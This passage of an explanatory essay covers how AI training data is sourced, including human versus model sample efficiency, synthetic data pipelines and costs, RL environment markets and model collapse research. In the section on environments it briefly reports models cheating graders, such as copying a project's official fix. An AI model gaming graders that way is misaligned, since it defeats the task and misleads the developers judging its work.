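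He estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and calls the difference from leading models "close to a million fold". A comment under Vladimir Nesov's 2024 post *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* puts the difference at about 10,000-fold. The table shows why the ratios differ.

| Comparison | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
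| Comment under Nesov's post | 1.5 billion tokens (implied) | 15 trillion | 10,000 |
| Patel's person, the comment's model | 200 million | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Patel, with a low count for the model | 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| Patel, with a high count for the model | 200 million | 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| A 12-year-old and Llama 4 Scout | 130 million | 40 trillion | 300,000 |

Patel's "million" would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, which is possible on his figures but well above any count in the earlier table. The commenter seems to assume that people take in over seven times as much language as Patel assumes. Even the figure for the 12-year-old, based on a round estimate of 100 million words, may be too high. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that young children hear a few million adult words a year, which would add up to tens of millions by age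 12.

Whichever ratio is right, it compares learners who end up knowing different things. A person masters a language or two and a few subjects, while a model learns something about almost everything people write about. But models trained on a human-sized amount of text aren't much like people either. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a person, and those models were good enough only for fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

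Patel's better argument compares how people and pretrained models learn an additional skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. But to teach a pretrained model a new skill, he says, developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking guides. The model already has broad knowledge from pretraining, so the difference can't be explained by the model starting from nothing.

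Driving is a more disputed example. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even if we count 16 years of childhood, self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of this gap to the car's small computer. Tesla's has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion heavily compressed weights, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. A commenter on the essay objects that even on a bigger computer, no known algorithm could learn from 18 years of general experience and then master driving in 30 hours. The essay's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but no one has tried this, so the objection remains unanswered.

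### Possible explanations for the gap

The believer in Patel's debate credited evolution with much of our learning. Patel now argues that the genome is too small for that. He puts it at 3 GB, with only 1–2% coding for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method and innate drives such as curiosity, which need much less space.

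There is good experimental evidence that prior knowledge helps. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters, and the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. However, the players' prior knowledge could have come from years of experience as well as from their genes, so we can't tell from this experiment how much evolution contributed.

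People also learn from their senses. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large 2026 text collection contains. Patel points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, which is strong evidence that no single sense explains the gap.

Brain size probably explains only some of it. The Chinchilla study's formula adds a penalty for a small model to a penalty for too little text:

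penalty = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part that neither a larger model nor more text can remove. If the other two parts are equal, an infinitely large model would remove the one that depends on model size, so the one that depends on the amount of text could double without making the total worse. With β at about 0.3, the text could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. Patel gets the same factor from the published constants. However, the formula describes one way of training language models and may not hold for brains.

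Another reply is that most web text is irrelevant to becoming intelligent. Researchers have tested this by removing the least useful pages, and Villalobos and colleagues found that the benefit was modest, smaller than that of tripling the dataset. Developers have also usually filtered their text before they count it. Suppose we generously multiply a threefold saving from filtering by fivefold savings each from repetition and from Kim and colleagues' methods. The combined 75-fold saving would still leave a 1,000-fold gap if the original gap were 75,000-fold.

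The training method may matter more. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games. So neural networks don't always need vast experience, at least in small, closed worlds. But in the detective game *Private Eye*, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for the human baseline. It also learns from less experience by doing more computation for each move it observes. Nobody has shown that the approach works across the range of tasks language models do.

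The gap in sample efficiency may not matter much commercially, because developers spread the cost of training over so many sessions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that even a model 100 times less efficient than a person could automate many jobs. Patel agrees for tasks common enough to train for in advance, but thinks the argument fails for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. Strong sales would not show that a model can handle problems it wasn't trained for.

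Models may also learn more efficiently within a context. In August 2025, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubted this because models failed at ARC-AGI puzzles, which people solve from a couple of examples. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that example much weaker, although 2025 models still did poorly at learning unfamiliar material from long instructions.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes the most ambitious reply, which is that developers only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as people do. This plan requires current models, which learn inefficiently, to be good enough at research to find such an algorithm, and nobody has yet demonstrated that they are.

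## How synthetic training data is made and what it costs

Forecasts of a text shortage cover only human-written text, but developers also train on a lot of text written by models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reports that NVIDIA used language models to rewrite about 2 trillion tokens of web text for one dataset. The Chinese developer Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of worked reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models.

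A model can rearrange the information it was trained on, but new information has to come from elsewhere, such as a source document, a stronger model, a program that checks answers or a human expert. This matters most to the developer of the best model, who has no stronger model to copy.

### Rewriting web pages

The most common way to make synthetic data for pretraining is to instruct a small language model to rewrite web pages, for example as lists of questions and answers. Each new document should contain the same facts as the original page, but the model may drop details, add false ones, or give thousands of pages the same tone and layout.

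In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to find out which rewrites work best. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each. In the rewriting tests, half of those tokens came from rewritten pages and half from good web pages in a collection called FineWeb. They scored each model by its average over 12 benchmarks.

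| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages rewritten as maths problems, plus originals | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables, plus originals | 14.83 |
| Rewritten as FAQs, plus originals | 14.45 |
| Rewritten as tutorials, plus originals | 14.30 |
| DCLM, the best ordinary web collection tested | 13.77 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, plus originals | 13.14 |
| Good FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |

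Changing a page's form helped more than paraphrasing it. All the scores are low because the models were small and trained only briefly, so a one-point difference may not carry over to a leading model.

### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a blog post explains how to remove limescale from a kettle, but the method is mixed in with adverts and a story about the writer's holiday. The steps below follow *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), except the fifth, which is general practice.

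1. **Remove duplicates.** If ten sites have copied the post, software keeps one copy.
2. **Check quality.** A small classifier scores every page, and only about the best tenth go straight into the training set. The kettle post fails.
3. **Rewrite.** A model with 1 or 4 billion weights rewrites every page in the pool. It cuts the adverts and the holiday and tidies up the instructions.
4. **Check quality again.** The classifier scores the rewrites, and the software again keeps about the best tenth. The kettle post now passes.
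5. **Remove test questions.** Software deletes text that shares long runs of words with benchmark questions. It should do this before the rewriting too, because a paraphrased test question may no longer match the original.
6. **Mix.** The training set combines equal amounts of good original pages and good rewrites. In the smaller experiments, a pool of 72 billion tokens yielded 7.2 billion of each.

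Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model. For each page it wrote eight versions, and each version earned a reward:

reward = 3 × (gain in quality) + meaning + structure + length

Another model rates quality on a scale up to 5. The last three terms are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. To pass all three, a rewrite must stay close to the original in meaning, keep the same kind of layout and be at most 25% longer. A rewrite that raises the kettle post from 3 to 4 and passes all three gets a reward of 6. One that raises it to 5 and fails all three also gets 6, so a rewrite can still make up for lost accuracy with polish. The checks still help, because without them the score of a 400-million-weight model trained on the results fell from 0.217 to 0.195, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

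That model scored 0.190 when trained on good original pages alone, so rewriting improved its score by up to 14.5%. The gain for a model with 2.8 billion weights was only 3.7%, from 0.354 to 0.367. Training the larger model for longer raised the gain to 4.7%.

Yu and Xiong also checked whether the computation would have been better used for more training. A 1.4-billion-weight model scored 0.297 with rewrites and 0.279 when it trained for four times as long on a wider selection of original pages. The same model did better, at 0.286, after the shorter training on only the best pages, which reduces the lead from rewriting from 0.018 to 0.011.

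### How much rewritten text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to generate the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clearer prose, turning web pages into questions and answers, and writing textbook chapters on keywords from the web. They then tested how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

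Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web pages. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy as ordinary pages alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. The best share of rewritten pages was consistently about 30% when they were rewritten as clearer prose, but when they were rewritten as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small experiments towards 30% in larger ones.

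A leading developer would probably see a smaller speedup, because the ordinary pages were unfiltered and developers normally filter theirs. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models.

DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) compared the company's rewriting method with other public datasets. Each synthetic dataset made up 40% of the training text, and the rest was ordinary web text from the RedPajama collection. The scores below are for models with 8 billion weights, trained on 180 billion tokens and tested on 14 benchmarks.

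| Added to RedPajama | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% |
| Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories) | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth (rewritten pages) | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb (rewritten pages) | 63.7% |

With BeyondWeb's data, the model needed only 23 billion tokens to match what RedPajama alone achieved with 180 billion. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, ran these tests on its own product, and it built BeyondWeb from selected high-quality pages. But the choice of pages probably isn't the main reason for the gain. In a smaller experiment, a model scored 49.2% with rewrites of good pages, 48.6% with rewrites of ordinary pages, and 45.6% with the ordinary pages unchanged.

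### Where the knowledge in a rewrite comes from

A rewriting model might add knowledge of its own, which would make the method a way of copying a stronger model. This is hard to rule out, as a test by DatologyAI shows. DatologyAI had Llama 3.1 8B continue halves of paragraphs from the web. A smaller model trained on 10 billion real tokens and 10 billion tokens of these continuations scored 46.2%, the same as one trained on 20 billion real tokens. Repeating the 10 billion real tokens gave 45.5%. The continuations seem to have replaced real text without lowering the score, but DatologyAI notes that Llama was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could have added facts from the rest.

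The same doubt applies to the other studies. The model that wrote Kang and colleagues' synthetic text was bigger than any model they trained on it. Yu and Xiong used two models to write theirs. The smaller had 1 billion weights, fewer than some of the models trained on its text, but a small model may still contain more knowledge than a larger one trained on much less text. The other started as Qwen3, which had trained on trillions of tokens, while the models Yu and Xiong trained on the synthetic text saw at most 85 billion.

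The writer's knowledge probably isn't what makes rewriting work, because writers that know more mostly don't produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.31 with a writer of 1 billion weights and 14.76 with one of 27 billion. Even for a student with 6.2 billion weights, moving from a 1-billion-weight writer to a 12-billion-weight one raised the score only from 16.85 to 17.06. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight writer was better than a 3-billion-weight one, but a 70-billion-weight writer was no better than the 8-billion-weight one. In BeyondWeb, the gains levelled off above 3 billion weights.

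So rewriting pages could plausibly work even for the developer of the best model, because the model that does the rewriting only has to be competent, not better than the model being trained. But rewriting can't add facts that the pages don't contain.

### Textbooks from a topic

In the second method, the model gets only a topic or keyword, such as "limescale", and writes a textbook chapter with explanations and exercises. Nearly everything in the chapter comes from the model, so the model's mistakes go into the training data. Thousands of chapters written from similar instructions can also turn out much alike.

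In Kang and colleagues' tests, training on textbook chapters alone produced clearly worse results than training on web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. For small models and datasets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

Much of the benefit of synthetic data may come from packing more information into each token. DatologyAI compared Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks generated by a larger model, with web pages summarised by an 8-billion-parameter model. Student models scored 47.1% with Cosmopedia, 46.7% with the summaries and 45.5% with neither. The summaries did almost as well as the textbooks, so the larger model's extra knowledge can't have contributed much in this test. A leading developer could use textbooks to organise information its best model already contains, or to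 train smaller models, but not to teach a successor new facts.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

In distillation, the developer gives questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers, often including the reasoning. This is common in post-training. Hugging Face post-trained its small model SmolLM3 almost entirely on output from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

A model can improve at mathematics with surprisingly few training examples. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) collects published results for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The base model solved 16.5% of the 2024 problems. Training it on 114,000 worked solutions raised that to 50.2%, but training it instead on just 1,000, selected from a pool of 59,000, raised it to 56.7%.

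More training examples generally improved scores on the hardest AIME questions. The model scored 28.4% after 1,000 examples, 52.1% after 10,000 and 64.9% after a million, although one set of 114,000 gave only 47.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of filtering, in which keeping hard examples works best when the source of the answers is reliable and data is plentiful, while keeping easy ones works better when the source is weak and the filter is good. They proved this for a very simple classifier, and the AIME results come from several studies with different datasets, so the fit is suggestive at best.

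A student model can also inherit its teacher's errors, and a weak student may copy the style of an argument without being able to construct one. Distillation can spread an ability to cheaper models or bring a trailing laboratory closer to the leader, but on its own it can't advance the leader, which has no better model to learn from.

### Keeping only solutions that pass a check

A program that checks answers can supply information that the model lacks. The developer gives the model a problem, collects perhaps 16 attempts, runs each through the checker, and trains the model on those that pass. As the believer in Patel's debate argued, even a rare success gives the model something to learn from, without help from a stronger model.

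A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 10% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess another 22.5% correctly, so about 69% of the solutions that pass an answer check will be lucky guesses. Guessing correctly is much harder when the answer is a number or a working program.

The filter also favours easy problems. With 16 attempts each, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gives about 14 correct solutions on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time gives fewer than one. Developers can limit the number of solutions they keep per problem or run more attempts at the hard ones, but at a success rate of 1%, each correct solution requires about 100 attempts.

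A program can sometimes write the problems as well. Given a template such as "A train travels *a* kilometres in *b* hours", it can choose new values for *a* and *b* and calculate the speed. This produces practically unlimited problems with known answers, though they all require the same skill.

### Training on synthetic data alone

*It's All Training* (2026), a September study from the AI company Pleias and several universities, combines these methods to train models only on synthetic text. The study started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources, such as cookery pages.

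A first model writes roughly 100 questions for each section of an article, varying the difficulty, language, style and type of user. One question in five calls for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the student model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently. Search software adds a related paragraph from another article, and a second model reads both passages and writes out reasoning and an answer. About 80 million tokens of source text became almost 80 billion tokens of training data, which also included arithmetic made from templates.

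The main model, with 594 million weights, scored 4.7 points below the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below on open-ended ones. It had trained on 158 billion tokens, compared with Qwen's 36 trillion. It beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, even after those models had extra training in the answer formats.

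SYNTH, the Pleias dataset, did less well in a comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, scoring 10.03, below both good FineWeb pages (11.82) and DCLM (13.77). They trained each model on 21 billion tokens and compared the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Pleias trained for much longer and had its models write out their answers, which suits a model trained on questions and answers. The size of SYNTH's advantage, and perhaps whether it has one, depends on the test.

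Among the main model's checkable claims about topics in the source articles, 79.3% were correct, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B. A larger Pleias model did worse on topics outside its sources. It declined to answer about 20% of the topics from its sources and 67% of other Wikipedia topics, and its accuracy when it did answer fell from 82% to 62%. Declining was sensible, but it also shows how little the model knew beyond its sources. Pleias searched 5,000 training questions for the test's wording, "What do you know about", and found no matches. The model therefore probably hadn't practised the exact prompt, but it may have practised other questions about the same facts.

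Stronger models helped make this data. The facts came mainly from Wikipedia, but Pleias trained both writing models on examples from an unnamed frontier model, and the writing model that produced the questions had 12 billion weights. The study therefore shows that a small model can learn a great deal from a small, well-prepared source, but not that a leading model could improve itself this way.

### What a trillion tokens cost

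Suppose generating text with a model costs $0.50 per million tokens. A trillion tokens then cost $500,000. If only one token in ten passes the filter, the developer has to spend $5 million generating 10 trillion tokens to keep one trillion.

A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. Paying people 10 cents a word to write them would cost $75 billion, or 15,000 times as much as the filtered synthetic text costs. Even at one cent a word, it would cost $7.5 billion.

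Yu and Xiong measured how many hours an NVIDIA H100 chip needs to rewrite 72 billion tokens, which allows a more realistic estimate of the cost of rewriting. The prices below assume that a chip costs $2 an hour and that one token in ten passes the filter. WRAP and ReWire are earlier methods. In ReWire, the model reasons about each page before rewriting it.

| Method and size of writer | Chip-hours for 72 billion tokens | Cost of a trillion tokens kept |
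|---|---|---|
| RePro, 1 billion weights | 727 | $0.2 million |
| RePro, 4 billion weights | 1,728 | $0.5 million |
| WRAP, 7 billion weights | 2,095 | $0.6 million |
| ReWire, 70 billion weights | 63,360 | $17.6 million |

A developer using a small model to rewrite text can produce a trillion usable tokens for less than many software firms spend on a single project. Finding enough source text is harder because, at this pass rate, the developer needs 10 trillion tokens of it, or fewer pages rewritten several times in different forms.

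Good reasoning data costs more per token, but training requires fewer tokens of it. At $15 per million tokens, the 2025 price of output from xAI's Grok 4, 59,000 solutions averaging 10,000 tokens each would cost about $9,000.

### The market for tasks and environments

Developers also buy practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region from raw data. Usually a program or another model scores each attempt. Unlike a worked solution, a task can produce new training data every time a model attempts it.

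Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain drew on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for an Epoch AI newsletter. These are the prices they reported:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |
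| Typical contracts | From $300,000 to over $1 million a quarter |

According to SemiAnalysis, the laboratories have outsourced much of the work of copying websites because it involves a lot of routine programming that is slow to do themselves. One environment can support hundreds of tasks. If a copy of Slack costs $300,000 and comes with 300 tasks at $1,000 each, every task costs $2,000, including its share of the copy. At $0.50 per million tokens, a developer could generate 4 billion tokens of text for the same $2,000.

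Part of the expense is making a grader that the model can't fool. In a programming task, for example, a model may look through the project's later versions and copy the official fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees called such cheating a top concern and said graders need many rounds of correction. The interviewees also found it easier to hire experts than to manage them and check that they weren't handing in a chatbot's work.

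Tasks must also be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a model has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

A bad task also wastes the computation spent on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that an average attempt at a frontier task uses about 100,000 tokens, or $1.50 at Grok 4's price. Mechanize expected the computation for each task to reach a few thousand dollars within a year, but it sells environments and so has an interest in arguing that expensive tasks are worth buying. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, although a reader replied that this was 10 to 100 times too low. If the true figure is near the top of these ranges, saving a few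 hundred dollars on a task makes little sense.

Total spending is substantial but well below what companies spend on computation. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, with nothing left for the environments themselves. By comparison, OpenAI's projected computing budget for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

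Text made to order is now cheap to produce, and so are variations on problems that a program can check. Realistic tasks are still expensive to produce because someone has to build the setting and decide what counts as a good result. Models can already write the code for a copy of a website, but one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that the copy is usually buggy and useless for training.

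## Whether training on model output makes models worse

People worry that training on synthetic text could cause model collapse, a loss of quality or variety when models learn from the output of earlier models. Some researchers use the term to mean error that keeps growing from one generation of models to the next, while others use it to mean error that stops falling as developers add data.

### Copies of copies

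A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and fit a new normal distribution to them by computing their mean and variance. We then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, fit another one to those, and repeat. Each fitted distribution stands for a model, and the numbers drawn from it stand for the next model's training data.

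The simplest estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the batch's own mean. The numbers in a batch lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too low on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n for a batch of n numbers. After r rounds:

expected variance = ((n − 1)/n)^r

With 100 numbers and 100 rounds, runs keep an average of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original variance. The median run keeps only about 13%, but a few runs keep much more and raise the average.

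Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, although its expected value never changes. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%.

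Bigger batches slow the loss of variance. With a million numbers per batch, 100 rounds remove only 0.01% of the expected variance. Ott (2025) finds in the master's thesis *Context Collapse* that collapse occurs in such simple cases unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use. If each batch is twice as large as the last, starting from 100 numbers, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value.

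Leading models train on trillions of tokens, but a rare subject may still have only a small sample. If one story in 1,000 mentions an otter, a batch of 1,000 new stories has a 37% chance of mentioning none. A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in a batch without otters would never write about them, and nor would any model trained on its stories. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the models produce a narrow range of output that hardly resembles the original data.

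### What happened to a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on this artificial text and repeated the process for several generations.

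They measured the results in perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 34. Training on the real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

In one version, later generations saw none of the original text. Shumailov and colleagues describe the drop in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Even if this means perplexity rose by 28, the models were still much better than before fine-tuning. But their text became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the second model in the chain wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and a later one wrote about translations into more than 100 languages.

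In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. This version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the study people cite as evidence that synthetic data is dangerous also suggests that keeping a little real data removes much of the danger.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

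Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data with adding to it, first in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real examples, and each later one learns from examples that earlier models labelled, with some random noise. For d inputs, n examples per round and noise of variance σ², the error is

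σ²d / (n − d − 1) × multiplier

and the multiplier depends on what happens to the old data:

| Training data in round r | Multiplier | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | r | 10 | 100 |
| All from the newest model, but r times as much | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| All batches so far, real one included | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/r² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the batch from round r makes up 1/r of the total, so its noise shifts the model by 1/r as much and adds 1/r² as much squared error. The sum of the 1/r² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are, even though only 1% of the examples are real by round 100.

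However, the first model, trained only on real data, has a multiplier of 1, so the other 99 batches raised the error by 63%. In this setting, synthetic data don't ruin the model if they accumulate alongside the real data, but they never improve it.

The language-model test used TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data here are synthetic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each model from scratch, had it write a new set of stories as large as the original, and repeated the process. The table gives the average prediction loss on unseen stories, where lower is better.

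| Model | Round 1, original stories | Round 4, stories added | Round 4, stories replaced | Round 4, replaced by an equally large total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested |
| Llama 2 design, 125 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

The last column shows that more data wasn't enough without the original stories. The second row shows that replacement does far more harm when the model sticks to its most likely words. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so collapse was probably worse than it would have been with random sampling.

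Adding stories even seems to have improved the models, but models with more stories also trained for longer. In a smaller experiment, one pass over a fifth of the original stories gave a penalty of 2.56. Adding three rounds of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28. Making three passes over the same original stories instead lowered it to 1.99 and took less training.

Accumulation also worked less well for images. In models that generate faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the pictures.

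### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds that a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data doesn't keep improving as the dataset grows, even if only 1% of the data is synthetic.

Suppose the true rule is *y* = 3*x*, but a flawed model labels the synthetic examples with *y* = 4*x*. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the best fit to the mixture is *y* = 3.1*x*. More data from the same mixture will bring the model closer to 3.1, and never to 3. For linear regression with many more examples than inputs, the error is roughly

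σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the true one. The first term shrinks as data grow, and the second is a floor. In the example, p is 0.1 and c² is 1, so the floor is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error in the slope.

The floor depends on the square of the share, so the result for a 1% share is less alarming than it sounds. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the floor for a 1% share is 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. For a 10% share, the ordinary error reaches the floor at 100 examples, and for a one-third share at nine.

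The floor also depends on several assumptions:

- The synthetic share stays fixed while the dataset grows without limit.
- The synthetic rule stays wrong by the same amount. In practice, a developer can use a better generator or discard bad output.
- The model has no way to tell which examples are synthetic. If it could, it might learn both rules and use the right one.
- The goal is to predict data exactly like the real data.

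The last assumption is the most doubtful for a language model. Dohmatob and colleagues call any data synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. If a developer wants a model that solves mathematics problems, ordinary web pages are synthetic by this definition, and carefully checked solutions may be closer to the target than the human text.

Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the error floor, but with enough real data the best weight is close to zero. Larger models can make the problem worse because they fit the wrong rule more closely, although the theory predicts that sufficiently large models are more resistant again.

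Dohmatob and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker than their theory. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on simple stories, had it write more, and trained new models on mixtures of the original and generated stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. Based on their theory, they expected improvement to plateau eventually.

Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that error may not keep falling is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that it doesn't grow forever when data accumulate, since the same model's error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

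### When synthetic data help

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) shows that the order of training can remove the floor for models that learn from one example at a time, as language models roughly do. The floor of p²c² remains when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, but disappears when all the synthetic examples come first. In the example above, the synthetic data move the slope towards 4, and the real data then pull it back towards 3. With enough real data, the slope gets as close to 3 as one likes, even if most of the training was on synthetic data.

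Li and Zou also work out exactly when the synthetic stage is better than skipping it. With one input, it helps if and only if

(synthetic rule's error)² + noise/M < (starting error)²

where M is the number of synthetic examples and "noise" is the variance of their random errors. Suppose the model starts with a slope of 0, so its starting error is 3, and the synthetic rule is off by 1. If the noise is 16, the condition becomes 1 + 16/M < 9, and three synthetic examples are enough. If the model already has a slope of 2.5, its starting error is only 0.5, and no amount of this synthetic data will help. Flawed synthetic data can therefore improve a weak model and still be useless to a strong one. Either way, the effect fades as the model trains on more real data.

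They tested these ideas on language models with 16.1 million weights, using Wikipedia text and imitations of it written by DistilGPT-2, a small model. Models trained on a mix containing 30%, 60% or 90% synthetic text stayed worse than a model trained on the same number of tokens of only real text. Models trained on the synthetic text before the real text came closer to the real-only model at large training budgets.

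In another test, Li and Zou gave every model the same real text, up to 50 million tokens, and varied the synthetic text that came before it. Synthetic text that imitated real text well helped the models, and 200 million tokens of it helped more than 25 million. Poor imitations, generated by DistilGPT-2 at a very high randomness setting, did lasting harm. The gain from the good imitations may be partly distillation, because DistilGPT-2 had learned from much more text than the real text given to the models in the test.

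### Whether a model can learn from its own output

There is a more basic objection to synthetic data. Everything in a model's output came from the model, so how could the model learn anything from it? Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

information in Z about X ≤ information in Y about X

The text a model writes can't contain more information about the world than the text it was trained on. Sampling at random makes the output more varied but adds no information about the world.

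The theorem does not apply when something other than the model contributes to the output. Search software can find a document that was not in the training text, and a laboratory instrument can measure something nobody has written down. A person who picks the best of 1,024 answers adds at most 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024, and a person who points out a mistake may add more.

A proof checker is a harder case because whether a proof is valid follows entirely from the rules of logic. In Shannon's sense, the checker's verdict therefore adds no information for a reader who knows the rules, but it saves them the computation needed to work it out. Similarly, the number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but someone who has seen only the number still learns something from being told the factors, without having to compute them.

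*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026) tries to measure this kind of gain. It argues that the standard measures, Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity, mislead here partly because they assume a reader with unlimited computing power. It defines epiplexity as the structure in data that a learner with limited computation can extract. Content the learner can't predict doesn't count, even if a simple program produced it. For example, a pseudorandom number generator computes its output from a short seed, but the output is noise to a learner that can't reverse the calculation.

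By this measure, processing existing data can create useful information for a limited learner, and the order of the data can matter. The paper gives ways to estimate epiplexity and reports that the estimates track how well models do on later tasks. This answers the objection in principle, but a particular batch of model output may still not be worth training on. A thousand paraphrases of one page, for example, may add very little that a model can learn.

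Search adds computation in the same way. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts. With 16 attempts and a reliable checker, it will find a solution about 81% of the time. Training on those solutions can make it more likely to succeed on the first attempt. Without a checker, the model could train on its most common answer, which would reduce random slips but reinforce the mistake if that answer is wrong.

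### Gwern's case for old models' text

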